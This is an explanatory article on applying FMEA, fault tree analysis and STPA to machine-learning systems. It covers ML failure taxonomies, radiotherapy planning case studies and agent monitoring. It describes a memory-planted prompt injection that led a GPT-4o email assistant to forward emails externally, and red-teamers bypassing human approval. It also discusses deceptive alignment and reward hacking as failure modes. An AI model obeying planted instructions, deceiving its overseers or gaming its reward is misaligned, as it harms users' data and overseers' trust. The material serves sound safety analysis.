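# Failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis and STPA applied to AI systems

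## What counts as a failure in machine learning, and Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis (FTA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are methods engineers use to work out how a system could cause an accident before one happens. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces FMEA and FTA to military technology, where such frameworks were in use by the 1940s, and to the Apollo programme. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the accident model behind STPA in the early 2000s and later developed the method with John Thomas. Engineers now apply all three to systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

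Suppose a car relies on a camera system to spot pedestrians. A fault is a defect or condition that can cause a failure, such as a training set with very few pictures of people at night. A failure mode is a particular way a component or process step can fail, such as the detector missing someone who is crossing the road. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions, such as the car holding its speed towards that person. Whether the person is injured depends on factors outside the camera system, including whether the driver looks up in time.

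FMEA works upward from each part or step to the effects of its failure, and ranks the failures. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) explains that FTA runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down to the combinations of causes that produce it. STPA looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a system of controllers, whether or not any part fails.

Safety standards now call for such analyses of learned components. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a function that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, points to an annex of ISO 21448 on machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, goes furthest. Developers who follow it must carry out a safety analysis of the AI system's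 outputs, according to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists FTA, FMEA and STPA among the recommended methods. ISO already lists the document for revision. Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report that describes methods without requiring them. It is still current, but ISO/IEC is drafting a specification with the same title, TS 22440, and closed the comment period on one of its parts in April 2026.

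### The seventeen failures of the 2019 list

An analyst needs to know how learned components fail before using any of these methods on them. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to collect these failure modes in one place. Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the preceding two years, and practitioners were struggling to keep up. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft and three at Harvard, in the law school and the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

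The taxonomy was meant to give software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Its authors tried an early version on Microsoft's own security and machine-learning teams, 23 external partners, and standards and government bodies, and then revised it. During these trials, developers and lawyers kept translating machine-learning failures into familiar software attacks, such as data theft, so much of the text explains how the two differ.

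The list divides failures into intentional ones, caused by an adversary who wants to change a result, extract private training data or steal the model, and unintentional ones, which involve no adversary. The table gives all seventeen failures, numbered as in Microsoft's online edition.

| No. | Failure | What happens | Compromises | Attacker's knowledge | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
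| 1 | Perturbation | Attacker alters an input to get a chosen answer | Integrity | Black or white box | No |
| 2 | Poisoning | Attacker contaminates the training data | Integrity | Black box | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | Attacker recovers private features through queries | Confidentiality | Black or white box | No |
| 4 | Membership inference | Attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | Black box | No |
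| 5 | Model stealing | Attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | Confidentiality | – | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | Attacker puts the model to a task its makers did not intend | Integrity, availability | – | No |
| 7 | Physical adversarial example | A specially made object misleads the model | Integrity | – | No |
| 8 | Malicious provider | Provider recovers a customer's training data | Confidentiality | – | Yes |
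| 9 | Supply-chain attack | Attacker tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | – | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoor | Provider hides a behaviour behind a secret trigger | Confidentiality, integrity | – | Yes |
| 11 | Software dependencies | Attacker exploits an ordinary bug beneath the model | All three | – | Yes |
| 12 | Reward hacking | System pursues the stated reward and misses the intended one | Safety | | |
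| 13 | Side effects | System disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal | Safety | | |
| 14 | Distributional shift | System cannot cope with surroundings unlike those it knows | Safety | | |
| 15 | Natural adversarial example | An unaltered but difficult input misleads the system | Safety | | |
| 16 | Common corruption | Fog, noise, tilting or zooming defeats the system | Safety | | |
| 17 | Incomplete testing | Developers skip the conditions in which the system will work | Safety | | |

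The taxonomy notes whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model, integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can access it. The taxonomy is also meant to record what the attacker must know. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the responses, while in a white-box attack they know the algorithm or can read the model's source code. Only four of the eleven attacks are labelled this way, so an engineer cannot use the label to sort the list by difficulty.

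The examples come from published experiments. In one, researchers added malicious records to a dataset for predicting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. When 8% of the data was poisoned, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. In another, researchers copied a credit-risk model from the platform BigML within ten minutes, using 1,150 queries.

### Attacks without a break-in, failures without a malfunction

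Whoever copied the BigML model did only what a paying customer could do. The same holds for seven of the eleven attacks, which "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" classifies as violating no traditional rule of access or authorisation. The people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, needed only Twitter accounts. Passwords and permission checks are of little use against such attacks, because the attacker is allowed to send the query and an access log will show normal traffic. Defenders have to monitor the data and the outputs instead. The law is also hard to apply, since computer-crime statutes tend to depend on unauthorised access. The paper's summary table marks the malicious provider's attack as a violation, but the text adds that the contract may decide whether any authorisation problem exists.

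An attack that reaches the system through the same channel as ordinary use can cause the same failure mode as an accident. For example, noise that an adversary adds to an image and noise from a cheap sensor may both make a detector miss a pedestrian. A hazard analysis then has one failure mode with two causes, and road tests can estimate the frequency of only the accidental one.

The definition of unintentional failures departs further from engineering custom, in which a part fails when it does not meet its specification. Siva Kumar and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They borrow the example of a robot whose designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, and which knocks over a vase on the way. This counts as a failure even though the robot did what its reward specified.

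ISO 26262 has trouble with such cases because its definition of a hazard requires "malfunctioning behaviour". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, had already recommended a wider definition. Their example was a driver who stops monitoring an automated steering function because they trust it too much, which can cause harm even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. They thought the existing rules could handle reward hacking, because they traced it to a fault in the reward function. On that reading, the robot is formally correct and its specification is faulty, which seems the better description.

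The phrase "formally correct but completely unsafe" fits some of the taxonomy's six unintentional failures better than others. It describes reward hacking and side effects well. An image classifier that mislabels a foggy picture is correct only in the narrow sense that the computer ran the trained model without error. The phrase doesn't fit incomplete testing, which is a shortcoming in how the system was developed rather than an outcome the system produces.

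### What Microsoft built on the list

Microsoft changed its development process across the whole company because of the taxonomy. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) turned the eleven attacks into a guide for security reviews. They matched each attack to a parallel in conventional security and gave most of them countermeasures and a severity rating. They also split perturbation into four variants. They compared forcing a chosen misclassification to a remote elevation of privilege and rated it Critical, because the attacker has in effect taken control of the model. Random misclassification resembles a temporary denial of service, and they rated it only Important. They left membership inference unrated because they regarded it as a matter for privacy staff.

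Marshall and colleagues also wrote a "bug bar", which Microsoft's security staff use to sort reported vulnerabilities. It covers only malicious behaviour, so it assigns no severity to the six unintentional failures.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's bug bar and made severity ratings depend more on consequences. The 2019 list doesn't include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that a language model then follows. Microsoft rates it Critical if it exposes another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the model's text, Microsoft treats this as a content issue and assesses it separately. It rates model theft from Critical, for confidential weights, to Low, for weights that are already public.

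The taxonomy and the later documents lack most of what an engineer would need to complete an FMEA, which scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The taxonomy has none of these scores. The later documents add severity for attacks, and Microsoft says that it also considers ease of exploitation, the closest equivalent to an occurrence score. Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately prescribed no mitigations, reasoning that defences depend on the scenario and the threat model.

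The list also doesn't cover how each failure affects the rest of a system. Fog may cause a car's detector to miss a pedestrian, but what happens next depends on the car's speed and on whether a radar picks up the same person. A general list can't include such effects because they depend on the particular design. An FMEA team can use the list at an earlier stage, to check that they haven't overlooked a way for the learned component to fail.

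### Are these failure modes at all?

Safety engineers had doubts about the list within weeks. In December 2019 Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, posted a link to it on a system safety mailing list. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, replied that many of the entries were failures of software components, while others were failures in the process of developing those components and so would cause the first kind. He asked whether combining the two was common.

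The complaint is fair, because poisoning, backdoors and incomplete testing all arise while people are building or acquiring the model, whereas a detector that can't handle fog, an example of common corruption, fails on the road. An FMEA team that scored incomplete testing and common corruption separately might count one risk twice, since the missing fog tests are why nobody noticed the weakness.

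One can reply that process steps have failure modes too, and that engineers have long analysed manufacturing steps as well as products. There is more reason to analyse the process when components are learned. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that under ISO/PAS 8800 the focus of safety work moves from the implementation to the data and tooling. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers the safety analysis of datasets and of the AI system in separate parts, which is roughly the separation that Pai found lacking. His objection is a reason to avoid a single flat list and to record process failures as causes, but not to drop them.

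Two years before the taxonomy appeared, Salay and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. ISO 26262 requires analyses such as FMEA to show how faults lead to failures, and they asked whether machine learning has any faults or failures of its own. They found distinctive faults in the training set, the learning algorithm and the layout of the network, but no distinctive failure mode. A fault can only raise the component's error rate, and the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input. Since most programmed software fails in the same way, they concluded that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applies. If they are right, most of Microsoft's list consists of causes of a single failure mode.

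"Incorrect output" is too coarse a category to derive requirements from, because different errors have different effects and call for different limits. Hawkins gives the example of a camera system that recognises stop signs. If it misses a sign, the car may not stop; if it reports a sign that is not there, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Hawkins requires the system to detect a sign within 80 metres correctly in 95% of frames, to have a probability above 99% per frame of reporting no sign where none exists, and to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

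Some entries on the list involve no wrong output. In model stealing and membership inference, every answer may be right, and the damage comes from what an outsider can learn from the answers. Salay and colleagues were writing about physical injury in cars, so they had no reason to consider this. They did recognise that nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, and that a training set is an incomplete substitute. This complicates their own argument, because without a complete specification it will sometimes be unclear whether an output is incorrect. Their conclusion still holds for the narrower task of tracing a known wrong output onward through the vehicle, where it matters little whether a programmer or a training run produced it.

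### Later lists, for AI agents

Siva Kumar and colleagues called their taxonomy a living document. In 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations catalogued the security failures in what is now MITRE ATLAS. The larger change came with AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them to reach a goal. An agent might read a user's mail, keep notes in memory, call other programs and pass work to other agents.

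*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 failure modes of AI agents. Microsoft presented it as a continuation of the 2019 work in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Ten of the failure modes are new with agents, such as an impostor that takes a legitimate agent's name and receives its work. The other 17, including hallucination, also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. Safety now includes social harms, such as a scheduling agent favouring staff in the United States over colleagues elsewhere.

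Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis. The work is closer to one than the 2019 list was. The team defines eight possible effects, from wrong decisions to loss of knowledge in an organisation, and suggests mitigations. But it gives no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, and the effects hardly help to set priorities because the team lists the same six for all six new security failures.

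Their case study is more informative because it follows one failure through one system. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write to its own memory. They sent it a harmless-looking email asking it to remember to forward replies about internal code to an outside address. The assistant leaked four of ten later emails on that subject. In the other six cases, it had not consulted its memory. When the team instructed it to check its memory before each reply, the leaks rose to more than 80%. Any developer might make that change to improve reliability, but here it doubled the attack's success rate, an effect that a list of failures considered one at a time would not have predicted.

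After a year of tests on deployed agents, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven more failure modes:

- compromise of the agent's supply chain
- hijacking of its goal
- false claims of authority between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a long session
- abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools
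- disclosure of the agent's internal design

The testers also reported rough frequencies, which neither earlier list had. They bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure, sometimes by wearing the user down with requests. Microsoft gives these frequencies in words such as "very high", so they are not yet occurrence scores.

The 2019 taxonomy was written for models that receive a query and return a prediction, and several of its entries have since changed. Its supply-chain attack involved a tampered model file, and in one case it cites, a mismatched digital fingerprint pointed to the tampering. To attack an agent this way, someone may only need to edit the plain-language description of a tool, which the agent reads and follows, without changing any program code. Attackers also need less access than in 2019, when they at least had to query the model. The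 sender of the poisoned email never queried the assistant, which leaked the messages using permissions its owner had given it.

Session contamination is the hardest of the new failures to fit into a list of this kind. The attacker introduces material early in the session that biases later steps, and neither that material nor any single step looks abnormal. A defender has to analyse behaviour over the whole session to catch it, and most of the systems Microsoft tested could not do this.

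## Failure mode and effects analysis: listing and scoring failures

In an FMEA, a team breaks the system into parts, or the work into steps. For each part or step they write down how it could fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow from it. They then give three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect would be, occurrence (O) how often the failure is likely to arise, and detection (D) how likely it is to escape notice until it does harm. A high D therefore means that a failure is hard to detect, which newcomers often read the wrong way round. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

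RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number, the product of the severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) scores, lies between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the rows that have the highest numbers, changes the design or adds controls, scores those rows again, and revises the table as the system changes. For a car's pedestrian detector, more night-time training images might lower O, a radar that catches what the camera misses would lower D, and a lower top speed would lower S.

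### The trained model or the process that makes it

With a learned component, the team first has to decide what to analyse. A parts list works for a pump, whose seal and motor each have their own function, but it is of little use for a neural network, because none of the network's millions of numerical weights has the specific function of recognising pedestrians. The team can treat the whole model as one component whose outputs may be wrong, or they can analyse the steps people take to build it.

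*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example FMEA of the model itself. The component is the mechanism meant to align the model with its developers' aims, such as training on human ratings of its answers. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which the model appears to share those aims while pursuing others, and the cause is training that rewards outputs that trick the human raters. The example rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, because a successful deception is by definition not obvious. S and D would both be 10, so the RPN would be 100 times O, which the team would have to choose without a failure record because nobody has one.

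In 2025 Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, analysed the development process instead. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They adapted the process FMEA that factories use for manufacturing steps, an approach that ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety mentions with little guidance on how to carry it out. Their pipeline has eleven steps:

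1. Specify which data the model needs
2. Gather the data
3. Import the data into storage
4. Check the quality of the data
5. Clean and transform the data (preprocessing)
6. Train the model
7. Adjust the model's settings
8. Examine the model's performance and errors
9. Put the model into service
10. Validate the model on data it has not seen
11. Study how the model performs in use

At each step, the team uses guide words such as "Missing", "Incorrect" and "Too little" to think of failures. In one row for preprocessing, the guide word is "Missing" and the failure mode is insufficient data preprocessing. The cause is poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model, and the control is a standard procedure for cleaning data. Torc's template already lists failure modes, causes and controls, and the team adds scores, actions and the people responsible.

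This approach is practical because developers can change a data-cleaning procedure, and an assessor can check that they followed it, without either understanding the network's internals. But a team could carry out all eleven steps well and still produce a detector that misses people in fog. Some controls also match their causes only loosely. For poorly chosen input features, the template recommends documenting the transformations, which would help someone trace the mistake later but not prevent it. The template also puts deployment before validation, although one deployment control is a performance threshold that the model must meet first.

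Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they still needed a proof of concept to show the method's benefits in use. A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), *The ML FMEA in Action*, draws on applications of the method and covers the car industry, aerospace, industrial robotics and defence. It describes the method as a practical toolset. Adoption shows that teams can fill in the table, but testing whether this prevents failures would require comparing projects that used the method with projects that did not.

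### A radiotherapy planner, scored by its developers

One of the fullest published FMEAs of an automated system covers the Radiation Planning Assistant, which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed largely for clinics short of specialists. It produces a radiotherapy plan from a CT scan and a physician's order. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) examined the version for cervical cancer. Much of that version was conventional software. For example, it outlined the pelvic bones by fitting previously outlined scans to the new patient's scan. Later versions rely more heavily on AI.

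Kisling and colleagues analysed the whole clinical workflow, from the CT scan to the physician's approval of the plan, so their table includes staff mistakes as well as software errors. Three medical physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the workflow into 30 steps. The physicists then identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes, and six colleagues in South Africa and Botswana checked that the list fitted their clinics. The three physicists scored each cause separately and agreed on every score as a group.

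The failure with the highest RPN was a misplaced isocenter. The isocenter is the point in the body where the treatment beams meet. Staff mark it with three small markers on the patient's skin, which the software locates on the scan. If the scan also shows a wire or another marker, the software may set the isocenter at the wrong point, and the beams will miss their target. The physicists scored this failure O 7, S 9 and D 8, so the RPN was 7 × 9 × 8 = 504.

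The developers then added a separate algorithm that locates the isocenter in a different way, and the system sends the plan to a person if the two results disagree. The plan document also guides staff through a manual check. With these checks, the physicists lowered D to 5, and the RPN fell to 9 × 7 × 5 = 315.

On the radiotherapy scale they used, a D of 8 means that about 15% of failures go undetected, and a D of 5 about 2%. An O of 7 means that the failure occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. By these scores, undetected misplacements drop from at most 15 per 10,000 patients to at most 2. This is a much larger proportional improvement than the fall from 504 to 315, because each step on the scale is closer to multiplying the underlying rate than to adding a fixed amount to it.

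Across all the causes, the extra checks cut the mean RPN from 91 to 68, and the number of rows at 200 or more from 15 to 7. The whole reduction came from lower D scores, which the group estimated. It rated each check as very, moderately or somewhat effective, assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of the previously undetected failures, respectively, would still get through, and converted the result back into a score. No added check covered a physician approving a plan without reviewing it thoroughly, so that row stayed at 300 and moved from fourth place to second.

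Some occurrence scores had better support. Where an algorithm had failed during tests on about 500 patient scans, the team calculated O from the number of failures. Two failures in 500 is 0.4%, which scores 6. Most failure modes never appeared in the tests, so the physicists estimated their O scores from experience, as they did for human errors. Every S and D score was also an estimate.

A test of 500 scans provides little information about the worst failures. Even one failure in 500 scans is a rate of 0.2%, which is too high for an O of 4 or less. Yet 20 of the 22 rows with a severity of 9 or 10 have such a score, so those scores could not have come from counting failures. If a failure never appears in 500 scans, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, which would score 7. One row, an isocenter misplaced through an error in the algorithm, had an O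 of 4 and an RPN of 288 without the extra checks. With an O of 7, its RPN would have been 504, tied for the highest. Kisling and colleagues called their results subjective and planned to revise the scores as they gathered more data.

### What reviewers caught when researchers planted errors

The MD Anderson group later tested detection directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers found. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues took the errors from a later FMEA of the same tool, which lets us compare the team's D scores with the results. The team had given a D of 2 to selecting the wrong lymph nodes on an order form, which implies that about one such error in 500 escapes notice, but two of four trainee oncologists missed it. They had given a D of 5 to a target outline with slices missing, which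 implies that 2% escape, but every physicist who took the final version of that test missed it.

The comparison is rough, because D covers every check before harm occurs and each test covered only one, but the gap is too wide to ignore. The test also showed the developers what to fix. After the trainees complained that the form crammed its information into a list, the developers rearranged it, and five new trainees caught every error. Another reviewer, a radiation therapist, noticed all the planted errors in a set of CT scans and said so aloud, but became distracted and approved the scans anyway. An FMEA table would need separate rows for failing to notice an error and for approving the scans after noticing one.

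Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, ran a harder test on a prototype for prostate cancer. Five physicists reviewed 20 plans, five of which contained a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both. The margin is the extra space around a target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The planted margins were 3 mm instead of the 4 to 6 mm the protocol required. A plan with too small a margin looks acceptable because it meets its dose goals for the target as drawn. When measured against the correct target, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

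The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two never checked them and so missed every error. The other three found all four wrong margins but accepted only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 plans with correct margins, for specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. Neither a label reading "NonStandardMargin" nor an added reference outline helped. Some reviewers had tried to redraw the margins in their own software, which produces slightly different outlines from the planning tool.

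The D score does not account for false alarms. A reviewer who catches every error but also flags 14 of 16 correct plans would earn a low D, but colleagues could hardly act on the warnings. The study was small, with five reviewers from one institution and only prostate plans. The reviewers also worked without the order form on which the mistakes were made. Court and colleagues justify this by arguing that reviewers often don't read such documents. A hospital that requires its physicists to compare the plan with the form might do better.

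The developers are now changing the order form to let each hospital set default margins and to alert staff who depart from them. This should make the error rarer, whereas another review would only offer another chance to catch it. Such redesigns are uncommon. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 studies, three-quarters of which used FMEA, and found that few proposed changing the process to remove the source of a failure. The recommended fixes tended to add to a department's workload.

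### Language models as FMEA assistants

A thorough FMEA takes a team many hours, and its members can only list failures they think of. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues tested whether language models could find failures that earlier analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant had missed. One of those analyses had already listed 290 failure modes. Physicists, engineers and software developers each prompted one of four models in their own way, sometimes supplying the user guide. The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or too vague and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were new and usable.

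The three failure modes with the highest expert scores all concerned responsibility. In the highest-scoring one, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has already done it (S 8, O 5, D 9, RPN 360). In another, everyone leaves the validation to someone else, and in the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible but thought their own division of duties made them unlikely. Most of the 79 failure modes were minor, and only these three passed the RPN threshold of 125 that an earlier study used.

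The models also scored the failures, and the experts scored them again without looking at the models' scores. The models' mean RPN was 110 and the experts' was 36. On average, the models rated severity at 7.3 against the experts' 4.1, and detection (D) at 5.4 against 2.8. The models' occurrence scores were slightly lower than the experts'. Part of the RPN gap arose because the team kept the higher RPN when overlapping proposals had different ones.

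Nair and colleagues treat the gap as a reason for experts to check the models' scores. That is sensible for severity, where clinical knowledge matters most. For detection, it is less clear whether the experts or the models were more accurate. Nobody measured detection for these 79 failures, and when Nealon and colleagues did measure it on the same tool, some of the expert scores were far too optimistic. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists less subjective and more consistent scoring as a benefit of automating FMEA. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and the same review lists scarce and noisy failure data as a limitation. For now, the models are more useful for proposing failures than for ranking them.

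### The arithmetic of the risk priority number

Even if every score were accurate, the RPN would be a poor way to combine them. A failure with S 10, O 2 and D 5 has an RPN of 100, and so does one with S 2, O 5 and D 10. A team that sorts by RPN would give both the same priority, although on the radiotherapy scale the first is a catastrophe and the second an inconvenience.

The underlying problem is that the scores are ranks, but multiplication treats them as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the probability scales, doubling a score can also mean different increases in probability. Raising O from 3 to 6 on the radiotherapy scale means a tenfold increase in frequency, from 0.05% to 0.5%, while raising D from 2 to 4 means a fivefold increase in missed failures, yet both changes double the RPN. Many combinations also tie, since the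 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products.

A severe failure can have a lower RPN than a milder one. In the table for the Radiation Planning Assistant, with the extra checks in place, entering the wrong patient's name has an RPN of 90 (S 10, O 1, D 9), while positioning a patient poorly for the scan has 168 (S 4, O 6, D 7). To avoid overlooking severe failures, Kisling and colleagues separately listed every failure with a severity of 9 or more, whatever its RPN. Teams also use different RPN thresholds for action. In the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, the most common threshold was an RPN above 100, but ten studies set it lower and six set it at 150 or higher. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing RPNs between hospitals because the scales and working practices differ.

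In 2019 the car industry's American and German trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a lookup table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. It rates each combination of scores High, Medium or Low. For a High rating, the team must improve the controls or record why the existing ones are enough. Of the two failures that tied at 100, the table rates the catastrophic one Medium and the inconvenience Low. The handbook was not written for radiotherapy scores, but its table rates the misplaced isocenter High both with and without the extra checks. That seems fair for a severe failure that still occurs in up to 1% of cases.

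Action Priority is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. An occurrence score of 1 gives a Low rating however severe the failure, so the wrong patient's name would still rank below poor positioning. The deceptive model described earlier, with S and D at 10, would be rated Low if the team chose an O of 1 and High if they chose 2. If nobody has observed a failure, the team may have no evidence for choosing between 1 and 2.

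### Scoring the failures of AI agents

Developers have begun to adapt FMEA to AI agents, which can fail between the steps of a task as well as within them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that adds planning and action failures for single agents, and communication failures for groups of agents. For each failure, it lists typical causes, controls and the signals engineers might use to detect it.

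In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the US company Reins AI, changed the scoring. They apply FMEA while the agent is running, to decide which of the problems flagged by automatic monitors a person should look at. They score severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). Leaving out detection makes sense for a problem that a monitor has already found, but a failure that no monitor notices never receives a score, whereas in a conventional FMEA it would have a D of 10.

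They tested the method on an agent that examines financial documents for an audit. The agent had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and its cross-checking stage never received the documents it was meant to compare. The researchers generated records for 120 fictional companies, then copied the records for 100 of them and planted one error in each copy, which gave 220 runs. The monitors flagged 10,453 problems. The method sent 243 of these, about 2%, to human investigators and left the rest to automatic tracking.

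This saves a lot of labour, but the test is weak evidence for the scoring. It used severity alone, because Boston and colleagues had no basis for estimating probability or exposure from a single artificial system. They had also assigned a severity level to each monitor in advance, so those levels determined the routing. Of the 243 problems sent to people, 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files as documents, so its expected count was 20 when there were only 10. That left 23 for a person to examine. Of the problems left to automatic tracking, 10,057 came from one monitor and were caused by the invoice defect.

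The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, although Boston and colleagues had expected variation in the monitors' readings to reveal the errors. The agent misread the documents in the same way whether or not they contained a mistake. The researchers conclude that developers should repair such defects before expecting monitoring to catch errors in individual tasks. They have not yet tested the method on a repaired agent.

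## Fault tree analysis: tracing one accident back to its causes

An FMEA follows one failure at a time, but many accidents happen only when several failures combine. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident. Engineers choose one unwanted event, called the top event, and ask what could cause it directly. They then ask the same about each cause until they reach basic events whose probabilities they can estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of the method.

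Logic gates connect the levels of the tree. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. Suppose the top event is that a car's computer reports a clear road when a pedestrian is on it. This happens if the camera and radar detectors both miss the person, or if the software that merges their results loses a correct detection. An AND gate joins the two missed detections, and an OR gate joins that combined failure with the software error.

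A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The example has two minimal cut sets. One is a camera miss together with a radar miss, and the other is a merging fault alone. Engineers usually worry most about cut sets with a single event, because that event can cause the top event by itself.

If the basic events are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

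AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is 1 minus the chance that none of the events happens. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same person 1 time in a million. If the merging software also loses 2 detections in a million, the top event has a probability of almost exactly 3 in a million.

Multiplying the two miss rates gives too low a figure if the detectors tend to miss the same people. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several parts that were assumed to be independent fail together. Suppose 5% of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. Out of a million pedestrians, each detector misses 1,000, and 50 of those misses are shared. The other 950 misses of each detector overlap by chance about once. Both detectors therefore miss about 51 pedestrians in a million, roughly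 fifty times the figure for independent detectors. The spray is a cut set with one member, so improving either detector in dry weather would hardly change the total.

### What a failure probability means for a neural network

A manufacturer can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps until they wear out. A neural network does not wear out, and a detector normally gives the same answer for the same image. The detector's failure probability is the rate of wrong outputs over the inputs it receives in use, so it depends on the surroundings as well as the model. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in one city, the same detector may miss many more in a snowier city.

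This also makes independence hard to achieve, because an image that is difficult for one detector is often difficult for another. Suppose fog affects 1% of images, and each of two detectors misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.05% in clear air. Each detector then misses about 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million, nearly always in fog. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces this explanation to 1980s research on conventional software, which found that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

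### Six channels on a driverless freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, examined whether cameras alone could detect obstacles reliably enough for a driverless freight train on open track at up to 120 km/h. The top event in their fault tree is the system signalling "no obstacle" when there is one. They allow this once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). They justify the limit by noting that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

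The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. In the fault tree, the module misses an obstacle if both channels fail together, or if they disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement.

The next step is a test for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images that the network identifies as obstacles into classes, so that any image in a class can change gradually into any other without changing the network's answer. They then calculate how many random images a tester must draw before every class has turned up. They include an imaginary class of obstacles that the network misses, and work out how many draws would probably reveal it. If no such obstacle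 appears within that many draws, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

The number of test images needed depends on how rare the obstacle type is. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one example, the tester needs about 3,000 images if the type makes up 1 in 1,000 of all obstacles, and about 3 million if it makes up 1 in a million. The image collection also has to contain the rare type. If it has no fallen trees, for example, testing cannot show that the network misses them.

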